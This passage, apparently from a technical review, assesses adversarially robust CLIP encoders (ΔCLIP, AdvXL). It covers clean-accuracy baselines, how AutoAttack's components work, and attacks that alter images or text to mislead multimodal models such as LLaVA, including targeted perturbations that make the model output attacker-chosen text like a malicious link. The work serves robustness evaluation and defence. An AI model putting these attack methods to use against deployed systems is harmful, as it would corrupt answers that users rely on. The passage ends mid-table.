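Comparing ΔCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP mixes the accuracy lost by making the model robust with the accuracy gained from a larger model and newer data. ΔCLIP's image encoder has about twice as many weights, and its dataset is more than three times as large.

*CLIPA-v2* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) already provides a much closer match, a non-robust ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B that, like ΔCLIP, finished training on 336-pixel images. Two of the three researchers also worked on ΔCLIP.

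| Clean score, % | CLIPA-v2 | ΔCLIP | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.8 | 74.8 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 82.7 | 46.1 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 94.4 | 91.3 | 3.1 |
| ObjectNet | 77.4 | 63.3 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 72.8 | 68.3 | 4.5 |
| COCO, image to caption | 67.2 | 68.4 | −1.2 |
| COCO, caption to image | 49.2 | 49.2 | 0.0 |
| Flickr30k, image to caption | 90.3 | 90.7 | −0.4 |
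| Flickr30k, caption to image | 76.3 | 75.5 | 0.8 |

ΔCLIP is behind on all six classification datasets, by 12.4 points on average, and level in retrieval. It is slightly behind even on renditions and sketches, where it led OpenAI's CLIP. The largest losses are on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain difficult photographs, and the smallest are on artwork and drawings. Robust training may preserve the model's use of overall shape better than its use of fine detail, which the attack can alter, but accuracy scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

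Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's private training data tends to give unusually good results on ImageNet-A. The score of the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M supports this claim, as it is only 46.5%, about the same as ΔCLIP's. But CLIPA-v2 reached 82.7% after training on DataComp-1B, so ΔCLIP's web images can't be the reason for its low score.

The measured accuracy loss also depends on the baseline's image size. Before its final training stage, at 336 pixels, CLIPA-v2's model scored 81.5% on ImageNet and 76.9% on ImageNet-A. That stage added 0.3 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNet-A. Using a 224-pixel baseline would therefore barely change the measured loss on ImageNet but would underestimate it by almost 6 points on ImageNet-A.

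ΔCLIP's ImageNet gap varies widely with the baseline. ΔCLIP leads the LAION-400M model by 2.0 points but trails CLIP-336 by 1.8 points and CLIPA-v2 by 7.0. OpenCLIP's *Benchmark Results* also lists a newer and larger model, PE-Core-bigG, at 85.4%, which would make the gap 10.6 points. Of these four, only CLIPA-v2 shares ΔCLIP's architecture, image size and source of data.

### The nine other datasets

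Li and colleagues did not report scores on the nine datasets outside the ImageNet family, but two similar non-robust models can stand in for theirs. One is a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, and the other is a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion image-text pairs from the web. Both models take 224-pixel images. An early version of OpenCLIP's results table lists scores for both models.

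| Clean accuracy, % | ΔCLIP | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | ViT-H/14, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 91.7 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 |
| DTD | 60.0 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| EuroSAT | 37.8 | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 40.3 | 47.5 | 42.7 |
| Flowers | 77.0 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| Pets | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| Average | 71.5 | 80.2 | 79.1 |

Both stand-in models score higher than ΔCLIP on every dataset, by about 8 points on average. ΔCLIP therefore appeared to tie with OpenAI's CLIP on these datasets because its larger size and better data made up for the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Without EuroSAT, which accounts for much of the gap, ΔCLIP trails the first model by an average of 5.1 points and the second by 3.7.

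The ViT-L/14 is probably a good substitute for CLIPA-v2 here. Over OpenCLIP's full set of 38 datasets, it averages 66.3% and CLIPA-v2's model 66.8%.

Caltech-101 is missing from the table because OpenCLIP scores it differently from the ΔCLIP paper. OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 gets 92.3% in OpenCLIP's table and 83.4% in the ΔCLIP paper. LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* used the same toolkit as the ΔCLIP paper and reports 85.0% for the ViT-H/14, while OpenCLIP's table reports 94.2%. Combining these scores would have created a 9-point gap where there is practically none. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD, EuroSAT and FGVC Aircraft, OpenCLIP's table and the ΔCLIP paper agree to within 0.2 points for OpenAI's model.

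### Training length and captions

CLIPA-v2 isn't a perfect match either. Its first stage used 12.8 billion samples and ΔCLIP's used 5.12 billion, while the two later stages had the same number of samples in both runs. Li and colleagues measured what a longer first stage is worth for a ViT-H/14 on LAION-2B. Five times as many samples raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.1% to 77.9%. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, then 2.5 times as many should add

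$$3.8 \times \frac{\log 2.5}{\log 5} \approx 2.2$$

points. Part of the 7-point gap would then come from CLIPA-v2's longer training. First-stage image size slightly favors ΔCLIP, which used 112 pixels where CLIPA-v2 used 84. In CLIPA-v2's own tests, going from 70 to 84 pixels added 0.4 points. CLIPA-v2 also hid 30% to 40% of the image patches in the later stages to save compute, but at 30% this made practically no difference to accuracy.

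The captions also differ, since CLIPA-v2 was trained only on web captions. ΔCLIP's equal mixture of web and synthetic captions lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points in the ViT-B/16 test. Subtracting the effects of captions and training length from the 7.0-point gap leaves about 2 points attributable to the attacks, or about 5 if only the effect of training length is subtracted.

Captions may have less effect when the training dataset is large. *VeCLIP* (2023) added descriptions of what is visible in the image to web captions, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 10.5 points with 3 million training pairs but by only 0.9 with 200 million. Its captions helped, whereas those of Recap-DataComp-1B did harm, so the way captions are written and mixed clearly matters too. Adversarial training itself probably lowered ΔCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

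The captions help ΔCLIP in retrieval. The same mixture improved the ViT-B/16's COCO scores by about 5 points. Li and colleagues noticed that models trained on DataComp-1B do worse in retrieval than models trained on LAION-2B, so CLIPA-v2 is a fairly weak retrieval baseline. A non-robust model trained on ΔCLIP's captions would probably beat both ΔCLIP and CLIPA-v2. If it gained as much from the captions as the ViT-B/16 did, it would beat ΔCLIP on COCO by 3 to 5 points.

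These corrections can't explain the result on ImageNet-A. OpenCLIP's table includes a ViT-L/14 trained on web pairs from the same pool as DataComp-1B, but filtered differently. Its ImageNet accuracy is 75.5%, close to ΔCLIP's. It uses smaller images than ΔCLIP but scores 57.5% on ImageNet-A and 68.5% on ObjectNet, which is 11 and 5 points higher. ΔCLIP thus loses more on difficult photographs than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

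A better baseline for ΔCLIP may already exist. The clean training run that produced its text encoder presumably also produced a non-robust image encoder. If that run used the same captions and model size as ΔCLIP, this image encoder would be close to the ideal baseline, but the ΔCLIP paper doesn't report its scores.

### The same test for fine-tuning

For a fair comparison with ΔCLIP, TeCoA and FARE also need a matched baseline, which is the CLIP-224 model they started from. The table shows how many points each robust model loses relative to its own baseline. The second column covers the five ImageNet variants, and the third covers the eight datasets in the previous table. For ΔCLIP, the third column uses the two stand-ins.

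| Robust model | ImageNet variants | Eight other datasets | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE² | 10.1 | 9.9 | −0.4 |
| TeCoA² | 13.6 | 19.8 | 10.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 18.0 | 18.4 | 7.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 21.0 | 27.4 | 17.8 |
| ΔCLIP | 13.4 | 7.6 to 8.7 | −0.2 |

ΔCLIP loses less than half as much clean accuracy as FARE⁴ on the eight other datasets, but only a quarter less on the ImageNet variants. The variants favor models fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the eight datasets are the better test. ΔCLIP would probably do better in this comparison if its last training stage had stayed at 4/255.

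FARE² loses about as much clean accuracy as ΔCLIP, so clean accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer ΔCLIP, which takes far more compute to train. But ΔCLIP is several times as accurate as FARE² under attack at 4/255.

Fine-tuning has also improved since FARE. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports 2.5% more clean accuracy than FARE on average across ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The web-data method of Xing and colleagues loses only about 6 points on 14 datasets where the original CLIP gets 62.0%. Its main results are for attacks of 1/255, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a model trained to resist 4/255 would lose.

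### How fair "little-to-no cost" is

Wang and colleagues write that their models gain robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance" and can replace ordinary CLIP in many cases. This is mostly right for someone who now uses OpenAI's CLIP-336. Switching to ΔCLIP would lower ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points, leave average accuracy on the nine other datasets unchanged, and improve retrieval. No other robust model in their comparison comes close. Only users who work with satellite images or unusual photographs like those in ImageNet-A would notice a large drop. But ΔCLIP needs about twice as much computation per image as CLIP-336 because its encoder is larger.

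The claim that adversarial training loses almost no clean accuracy is too strong. A team about to train a ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B has to choose between training with and without attacks, so OpenAI's older, smaller model is not a relevant baseline. CLIPA-v2 suggests that training with attacks would lower ordinary accuracy by several points, and accuracy on difficult photographs by far more. That loss may well be worth accepting for a model that resists attacks.

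### How to measure the gap

1. Choose a non-robust baseline with the same architecture, image size, data, captions and number of samples. The best one is a second run of the same training program with the attacks switched off. For a ViT-H/14 this is expensive, but a pair of ViT-B/16 runs can show how much clean accuracy the attacks cost at a smaller scale.
2. If a second run is out of the question, use the closest public model and list the remaining differences. For ΔCLIP, that is ViT-H-14-CLIPA-336-datacomp1B, which is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.
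3. Check that the downloaded weights are the right ones. The public ΔCLIP model has an address ending in "l14_224" on Hugging Face, while its description calls it an H/14-336. Counting the weights and checking the input size settles which it is.
4. Test both models with the same toolkit, sentence templates and scoring rule, on complete test sets. Each model needs its own text encoder and its own image preprocessing.
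5. Keep datasets that either model trained on out of the average. For TeCoA and FARE, this means reporting ImageNet separately and treating its variants with caution.
6. Report the gap for every dataset as well as the average, because a single dataset such as EuroSAT can change the average by several points. Small test sets also give noisy results. With $n$ test images and accuracy $a$, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, which is about 0.2 points for ΔCLIP on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 1.1 points on DTD's 1,880 test images.

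## Testing the finished model with strong attacks

ΔCLIP classifies 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly under attack at 4/255. The best fine-tuned model in the same comparison gets 42.5%, and OpenAI's CLIP gets none right. On the nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet, ΔCLIP averages 56.3% under attack, about the same as FARE⁴ averages on unaltered images.

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because the result depends on the quality of the attack. When an attack fails, there may still be an image within the perturbation budget that would fool the model. A published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and adding a better attack to the test can lower it but not raise it.

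### What makes an attack strong

The number of steps in an attack is often used to judge its strength, but it can be misleading. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using seven fixed step sizes. The loss tended to level off early, below what a better attack could reach. Extra steps help only if the attack adjusts the step size as it runs.

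Restarting from several random points also helps, but it takes a lot of compute. One team tested its CIFAR-10 model with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, or 36,000 steps per image, and measured 52.81% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein's set of four attacks gave 52.84% with about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 gradient-free queries.

Varying the attack method is usually more effective than repeating the same one. Different losses lead the search to different images, and an attack that doesn't use gradients can succeed where the gradients point the wrong way.

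The attack also has to target the complete system. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests a defence for CLIP with PGD-100 and other strong attacks, but computes all of them against plain CLIP. The results therefore apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. ΔCLIP and AdvXL have no such added component, and their robustness is in their weights, so an ordinary gradient attack already targets the whole model.

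### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks by Croce and Hein. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The settings are fixed, so a tester can't weaken the attacks by choosing poor settings.

Two of the four use APGD. With a budget of 4/255 and 100 steps, it adapts PGD's step size as follows:

1. Begin with steps of 2ε, here 8/255. One such step can move a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
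2. At every step, compute the usual PGD move and blend it with the previous move, weighting them 75% to 25%.
3. After 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps, check the progress. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss so far hasn't risen since the last check and the step size stayed the same there.
4. After halving, return to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from it.

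APGD's large early steps explore the space within the budget, and its small later steps refine the best image found. Across 43 robust models, APGD reduced average accuracy to 48.5%, compared with 50.5% for the strongest fixed-step PGD with the same loss and number of steps.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with the cross-entropy loss, the usual classification loss $-\log p_y$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

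where $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, $p_i$ the resulting probability and $y$ the correct class. If the model is extremely confident, $1-p_y$ and all the other $p_i$ are close to zero, and rounding can turn the whole gradient into zeros. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a harmful image is nearby.

The other APGD attack avoids this by using the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

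$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\big(\max_{j\ne y} z_j\big) - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score. The loss is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. Multiplying all scores by the same number doesn't change the loss. In a CLIP-style model, each score is a cosine similarity divided by the temperature τ, so τ cancels out.

Suppose the correct class has a similarity of 0.30 and the next two have 0.25 and 0.20. The DLR loss is then −0.5 at any temperature. The total probability of the two wrong classes is 0.7% at τ = 0.01, but only about 2 × 10⁻²² at τ = 0.001. CLIP's lower limit of 0.01 on τ makes such an extreme case unlikely, so cross-entropy should usually work on CLIP-style models, and DLR protects against the cases where it doesn't.

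AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\text{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, running 100 steps for each. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, which have ten classes each, but only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

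The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, then checks whether that change is within the budget. It follows the gradients of the model's scores rather than the loss, so it still works when the loss gradient vanishes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, checks the model's scores and keeps the changes that help the attack, for up to 5,000 queries.

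Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The table lists five of the 49 by first author. The last was trained on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy left, % | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
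|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon, 2019 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang, 2020 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao, 2020 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Mądry, 2018 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Engstrom, 2019 | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

For each of the first three models, at least one attack does poorly because the gradients are misleading. Against Pang's model, an attack using the DLR loss succeeds on every image, while one using cross-entropy fails on almost every image. The output of Xiao's model jumps at many points, so a gradient is a poor guide to the output for nearby images. FAB fails completely against this model, and Square Attack does better than any gradient attack.

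The last two models come from ordinary adversarial training, and their gradients are informative. On both, targeted DLR alone finds nearly every error that the four attacks find together, and Square Attack is the weakest. If Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading, but this isn't proof, since Square Attack was also the best attack on most MNIST models, including Mądry's.

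### ΔCLIP's zero-shot results under attack

Wang and colleagues tested ΔCLIP with two of the four attacks, APGD-100 with cross-entropy and APGD-100 with DLR. They attacked 1,000 random images from each dataset at 4/255. The last column gives ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on the full test sets.

| Accuracy at 4/255, % | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | ΔCLIP | ΔCLIP, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 | 74.8 |
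| ImageNet-V2 | 30.6 | 23.3 | 49.4 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 21.6 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 41.9 | 40.7 | 81.5 | 91.3 |
| ObjectNet | 13.1 | 9.7 | 42.9 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.3 | 30.9 | 57.4 | 68.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 80.4 | 85.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 43.8 | 78.1 |
| DTD | 16.8 | 17.3 | 45.4 | 60.0 |
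| EuroSAT | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 37.8 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30.4 | 40.3 |
| Flowers | 12.4 | 12.2 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Pets | 55.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 92.1 |
| Average of the last nine | 23.3 | 23.8 | 56.3 | 73.0 |

ΔCLIP leads on every dataset except EuroSAT. It beats the better fine-tuned model by 17.5 points on ImageNet, even though TeCoA⁴ was trained on ImageNet's labels, and by an average of 32.5 points on the nine other datasets. OpenAI's CLIP-336 scores zero on all fifteen.

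With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 points either way. Apart from EuroSAT, all of ΔCLIP's leads are far larger than this.

ΔCLIP's weakest results are again on satellite images (EuroSAT) and difficult photographs (ImageNet-A). Under attack, it keeps 80% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet, but less than half on ImageNet-A and about an eighth on EuroSAT. FARE⁴ scores higher on EuroSAT, at 11.1%, but the dataset has ten classes of similar size, so a program that gave every image the same label would score about 10% under any attack. None of these models is usable on satellite images that an attacker may have altered.

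The results for the fine-tuned models provide a rough check of the test, because Schlarmann and colleagues, whose procedure Wang and colleagues followed, had already published measurements of the same models. For FARE⁴, both teams got 12.7% on Cars, 17.3% on DTD and 11.1% on EuroSAT. But on CIFAR-10, Schlarmann and colleagues got 34.6% and Wang and colleagues got 27.2%. That gap is too large to come from the choice of images, so something else in the set-up probably differed, perhaps how the programs enlarged the 32-pixel pictures. Even with the higher figure for FARE⁴, ΔCLIP would lead by 33 points on CIFAR-10.

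### The missing attacks

Wang and colleagues used only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, leaving out FAB and Square Attack. RobustBench, a project that ranks robust models, calls this pair a "cheap version" of AutoAttack in its software guide. Some papers report results from the pair alone as AutoAttack results, including *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026).

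The omission should make little difference for an ordinary adversarially trained model. On the two such models in Croce and Hein's table, all four attacks together lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points more than targeted DLR alone. But on a model like Xiao's, using only the two APGD attacks would have overestimated robust accuracy by up to 14 points.

The form of DLR that Wang and colleagues used matters more. On Engstrom's ImageNet model, accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted form and 27.7% under the targeted form. Wang and colleagues say only that they followed Schlarmann and colleagues, who used the targeted form, and that they used DLR "as in AutoAttack", which also suggests the targeted form. If they used the untargeted form, ΔCLIP's figures could be a few points too high.

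Running the full test would settle both questions at little expense. Each image needs up to 1,900 gradient steps, each using about as much compute as two forward passes, plus 5,000 forward passes for Square Attack. The total is equivalent to about 8,800 forward passes per image, or 7 × 10¹⁸ operations for 1,000 images at 336 pixels. At the price and chip efficiency estimated for ΔCLIP's training, the test would cost about $170 per dataset, or $2,600 for all fifteen.

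### Unequal conditions

ΔCLIP also differs from the fine-tuned models in ways unrelated to training from scratch. It has about twice as many weights, takes 336-pixel instead of 224-pixel images, and finished its training at 8/255 instead of 4/255. Other experiments indicate roughly how much each difference matters.

Model size seems to matter little for fine-tuned models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE at 2/255 to a ViT-L/14 and a ViT-H/14. Robust accuracy on ImageNet at the same budget was 47.6% for the smaller model and 48.4% for the larger, although the two started from different CLIP models.

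Larger images show more detail, but they also give the attacker more values to change. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) point out in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that higher resolution makes the attack stronger at a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Yet when they tested one of their ConvNeXt models at 320 pixels instead of 224, robust accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.4%.

The larger training budget also probably had little effect. Schlarmann and colleagues tested models trained at 2/255 and 4/255 against attacks of 2/255. Doubling the training budget raised average robust accuracy on 13 datasets by 2.8 points for FARE and lowered it by 1.3 points for TeCoA. If ΔCLIP behaves similarly, its last training stage at 8/255 changed its results against attacks of 4/255 by only a few points.

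These three differences might together explain about 5 points of ΔCLIP's lead. If so, most of the lead must come from the training itself, on billions of attacked web images. A FARE⁴ version of a 336-pixel ViT-H/14 would give a cleaner comparison, and fine-tuning one takes very little compute compared with training ΔCLIP.

### The small drop on Stanford Cars

ΔCLIP's accuracy on Stanford Cars falls only from 91.7% to 88.0% under attack, while FARE⁴'s drops from 63.8% to 12.7%. ΔCLIP's small drop is surprising because the model must identify a car's make, model and year from 196 classes that often look much alike, so an attacker should easily be able to make it mistake one sedan for another. ΔCLIP loses 10 to 14 points on aircraft, flowers and pets, which also require fine distinctions.

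The two Cars figures come from different sets of images, since the clean one covers the full test set of about 8,000 photographs. But chance can't explain the drop. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the true drop is probably between 1.6 and 5.8 points.

There is a plausible explanation for it. The web is full of car advertisements, and their captions often name the exact model. During training, the attack would push a photograph of one car towards the captions of similar cars in the batch, and the encoder would learn to resist exactly this confusion. A general fault in the test is unlikely, because the same attacks reduced OpenAI's CLIP to zero on Cars. The remaining worry is that ΔCLIP's gradients mislead the attack on these images. Several checks would help to decide:

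- Measure clean accuracy on the same 1,000 images that the attack used. This removes the sampling error from the comparison.
- Run FAB and Square Attack. If Square Attack fools the model on many images that survived APGD, the gradients are misleading.
- Increase APGD from 100 to 1,000 steps and add random restarts. Accuracy should barely change if the first attack was already near the worst case.
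- Raise the budget in stages up to 128/255. At that point the attacker can turn every photograph into the same flat grey, so no model can truly score above about 1%. A higher score would mean that the attack is failing.
- Attack a different model, such as FARE⁴ or the non-robust CLIPA-v2, and show the resulting images to ΔCLIP. They should fool it less often than images made for ΔCLIP itself.
- Search DataComp-1B for copies of the test photographs. If ΔCLIP trained on attacked versions of the same pictures, its result on them says little about new ones.

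Wang and colleagues report none of these checks for Cars, so the 88.0% is promising but unconfirmed. Even without Cars, ΔCLIP is more robust than the fine-tuned models, leading FARE⁴ by an average of 27 points on the other eight datasets.

### AdvXL under full AutoAttack

AdvXL has been through a stricter test. Wang and colleagues ran all four attacks on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, the selection that RobustBench uses. They also measured robustness to two kinds of change that the model had not met in training. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the three limits on the change δ are

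$$\max_i|\delta_i| \le \tfrac{4}{255}, \qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le 2, \qquad \textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i| \le 75$$

known as the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, earlier work | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L from Singh and colleagues, at 320 pixels | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
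| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The ViT-g/14 also beats the best earlier models under the two limits it wasn't trained on, by 14.2 points under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1. The margin of error with 5,000 images is about 1.3 points. These figures can't be compared with ΔCLIP's 60.0%, because AdvXL trained on ImageNet's labels.

The size of the images may help explain the high ℓ2 result. A 336-pixel image has 338,688 colour values, so an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 2 evenly over them can change each by only about 0.9/255, well within the ℓ∞ limit used to train AdvXL. If the attacker instead concentrates the change, the ℓ2 limit allows four values to go from 0 to 255, and the ℓ1 limit allows 75. Training with the ℓ∞ limit never produces such large local changes, which may be why accuracy is much lower under ℓ1.

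Image size also affects these results. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits cap the total change to an image, so a larger image spreads that change over more pixels. When Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L was tested at 320 pixels instead of 224, with no further training, its ℓ2 accuracy rose from 47.0% to 56.2% and its ℓ1 accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%. AdvXL's two largest models finished training at 336 pixels, so the 320-pixel figures are the right comparison.

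### How later attacks lower published scores

AdvXL's 71.0% was a record when it appeared in 2024. Wu and colleagues' model, trained with synthetic images, has since scored slightly higher, but by less than the margin of error. RobustBench lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under the best known attack. Its table for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, includes several models whose scores later fell.

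| CIFAR-100 model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Large WideResNet, adversarially trained with synthetic images | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 41.91% | 41.80% |
| Smaller WideResNet, adversarially trained with synthetic images | 38.83% | 38.77% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. It seemed to raise the score under AutoAttack by 2.1 points. But when an adapted version of APGD used a smoother approximation of the operation to compute gradients, the network scored lower than the original, so MeanSparse had weakened AutoAttack without making the network more robust.

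Better attacks lowered the scores of the two plain adversarially trained networks by at most 0.06 points. AdvXL and ΔCLIP are also plain networks, which is a good reason to expect their scores to hold up. AdvXL's scores are more reliable than ΔCLIP's because they come from the full AutoAttack.

No outside team appears to have published a test of ΔCLIP's or AdvXL's zero-shot performance under strong attacks. Malik and colleagues did attack AdvXL's encoders, but as part of a multimodal language model.

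### Larger budgets

Wang and colleagues tested ΔCLIP's zero-shot accuracy only at 4/255, even though its last training stage used 8/255. They used larger budgets only when testing multimodal language models. An attacker willing to make slightly visible changes could use 8/255 or 16/255, and the zero-shot results don't show how much accuracy would remain.

Results for fine-tuned models suggest the loss could be substantial. When Schlarmann and colleagues doubled the test budget from 2/255 to 4/255, average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 45.9% to 32.4% for FARE⁴ and from 43.1% to 20.5% for FARE², which was trained only at 2/255. So robustness extends somewhat beyond the training budget but declines quickly. Repeating ΔCLIP's test at larger budgets would need no more computation than the original, and would be worthwhile for anyone who plans to use the model where it will face determined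 attackers.

### Altered text

Neither AdvXL nor ΔCLIP trained on altered text. This rarely matters in zero-shot classification, because the user writes the class names. It matters when an attacker can influence the text, for instance in a search engine or a filter that finds unwanted images by comparing them with a query.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested image search by changing two characters in each query to move its vector towards that of an unrelated text. With an ordinary ViT-H/14 CLIP model, the right image was the top result in 58.6% of COCO searches before the attack and 39.3% after it. With robust image and text encoders, the share fell from 56.8% to 49.3%.

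LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning) makes the text encoder robust. It is named after the Levenshtein distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters. For each training caption, LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the text vector furthest. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the vector furthest. On a small CLIP model, this search took about 3 seconds for 128 sentences, while the stronger attack used for testing took 118 seconds.

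LEAF also rejects changes that create a new English word, since turning "cat" into "car" changes the meaning. The new text encoder lowered a robust ViT-L/14's clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 72.6% with this rule and to 65.5% without it.

On a ViT-H/14, the architecture of ΔCLIP, LEAF raised news classification accuracy with one character altered from 37.5% to 53.3%. Robust ImageNet accuracy at 2/255 dropped from 48.4% to 46.3%, a modest loss for protection against a second kind of attack. LEAF needed only 80,000 captions, so adding it to ΔCLIP would take little training, but ΔCLIP has a different text encoder that would need its own fine-tuning run. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained and attacked the image and text encoders separately, so an attacker who alters the image and the text together might still succeed.

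## Using the encoder in a multimodal language model

An attacker who can mislead a multimodal language model's image encoder can also corrupt the model's descriptions of images and its answers to questions about them. Under attack at 4/255, the open model LLaVA loses 96% of its captioning score when it uses OpenAI's CLIP as its encoder, but only 17% when it uses ΔCLIP.

### How an altered image changes the text

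LLaVA consists of an image encoder, a small projection network and a language model. The projection network converts the encoder's patch vectors (576 for a 336-pixel image) into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model processes these together with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time. An attack that shifts the image vectors also shifts the probabilities of the words in the answer, even though the question is unchanged.

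For an image $x$, a prompt $p$ and a correct answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{inst}}(x, p, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P\big(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x,\, p\big)$$

An untargeted attack alters the image to raise the language model's loss on the correct answer. A targeted attack alters it to lower the loss on text the attacker has chosen, such as a link to a malicious website. In both cases, the gradient runs from the language model back through the projection network and the encoder to the pixels.

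The contrastive loss trains a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. High robust accuracy in classification therefore doesn't guarantee a robust multimodal model, so researchers have to test the two separately.

### ΔLLaVA and Δ²LLaVA

Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with ΔCLIP as its encoder and called the result ΔLLaVA. Its only defence is the encoder, since the rest of the training used clean images. For Δ²LLaVA they added a second defence during instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to follow requests about images. This adversarial instruction tuning has the objective

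$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ L_{\text{inst}}(x+\delta,\, p,\, y)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the multimodal model. The attack now tries to make the model predict the wrong next tokens. Δ²LLaVA⁴ trained with PGD-3 at 4/255 and Δ²LLaVA⁸ with PGD-5 at 8/255. To save compute, Wang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights of the language model. Δ²LLaVA⁸ took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs.

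The next table gives results for captioning on COCO and for VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same image, and good models can exceed 100. The VQAv2 columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
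|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
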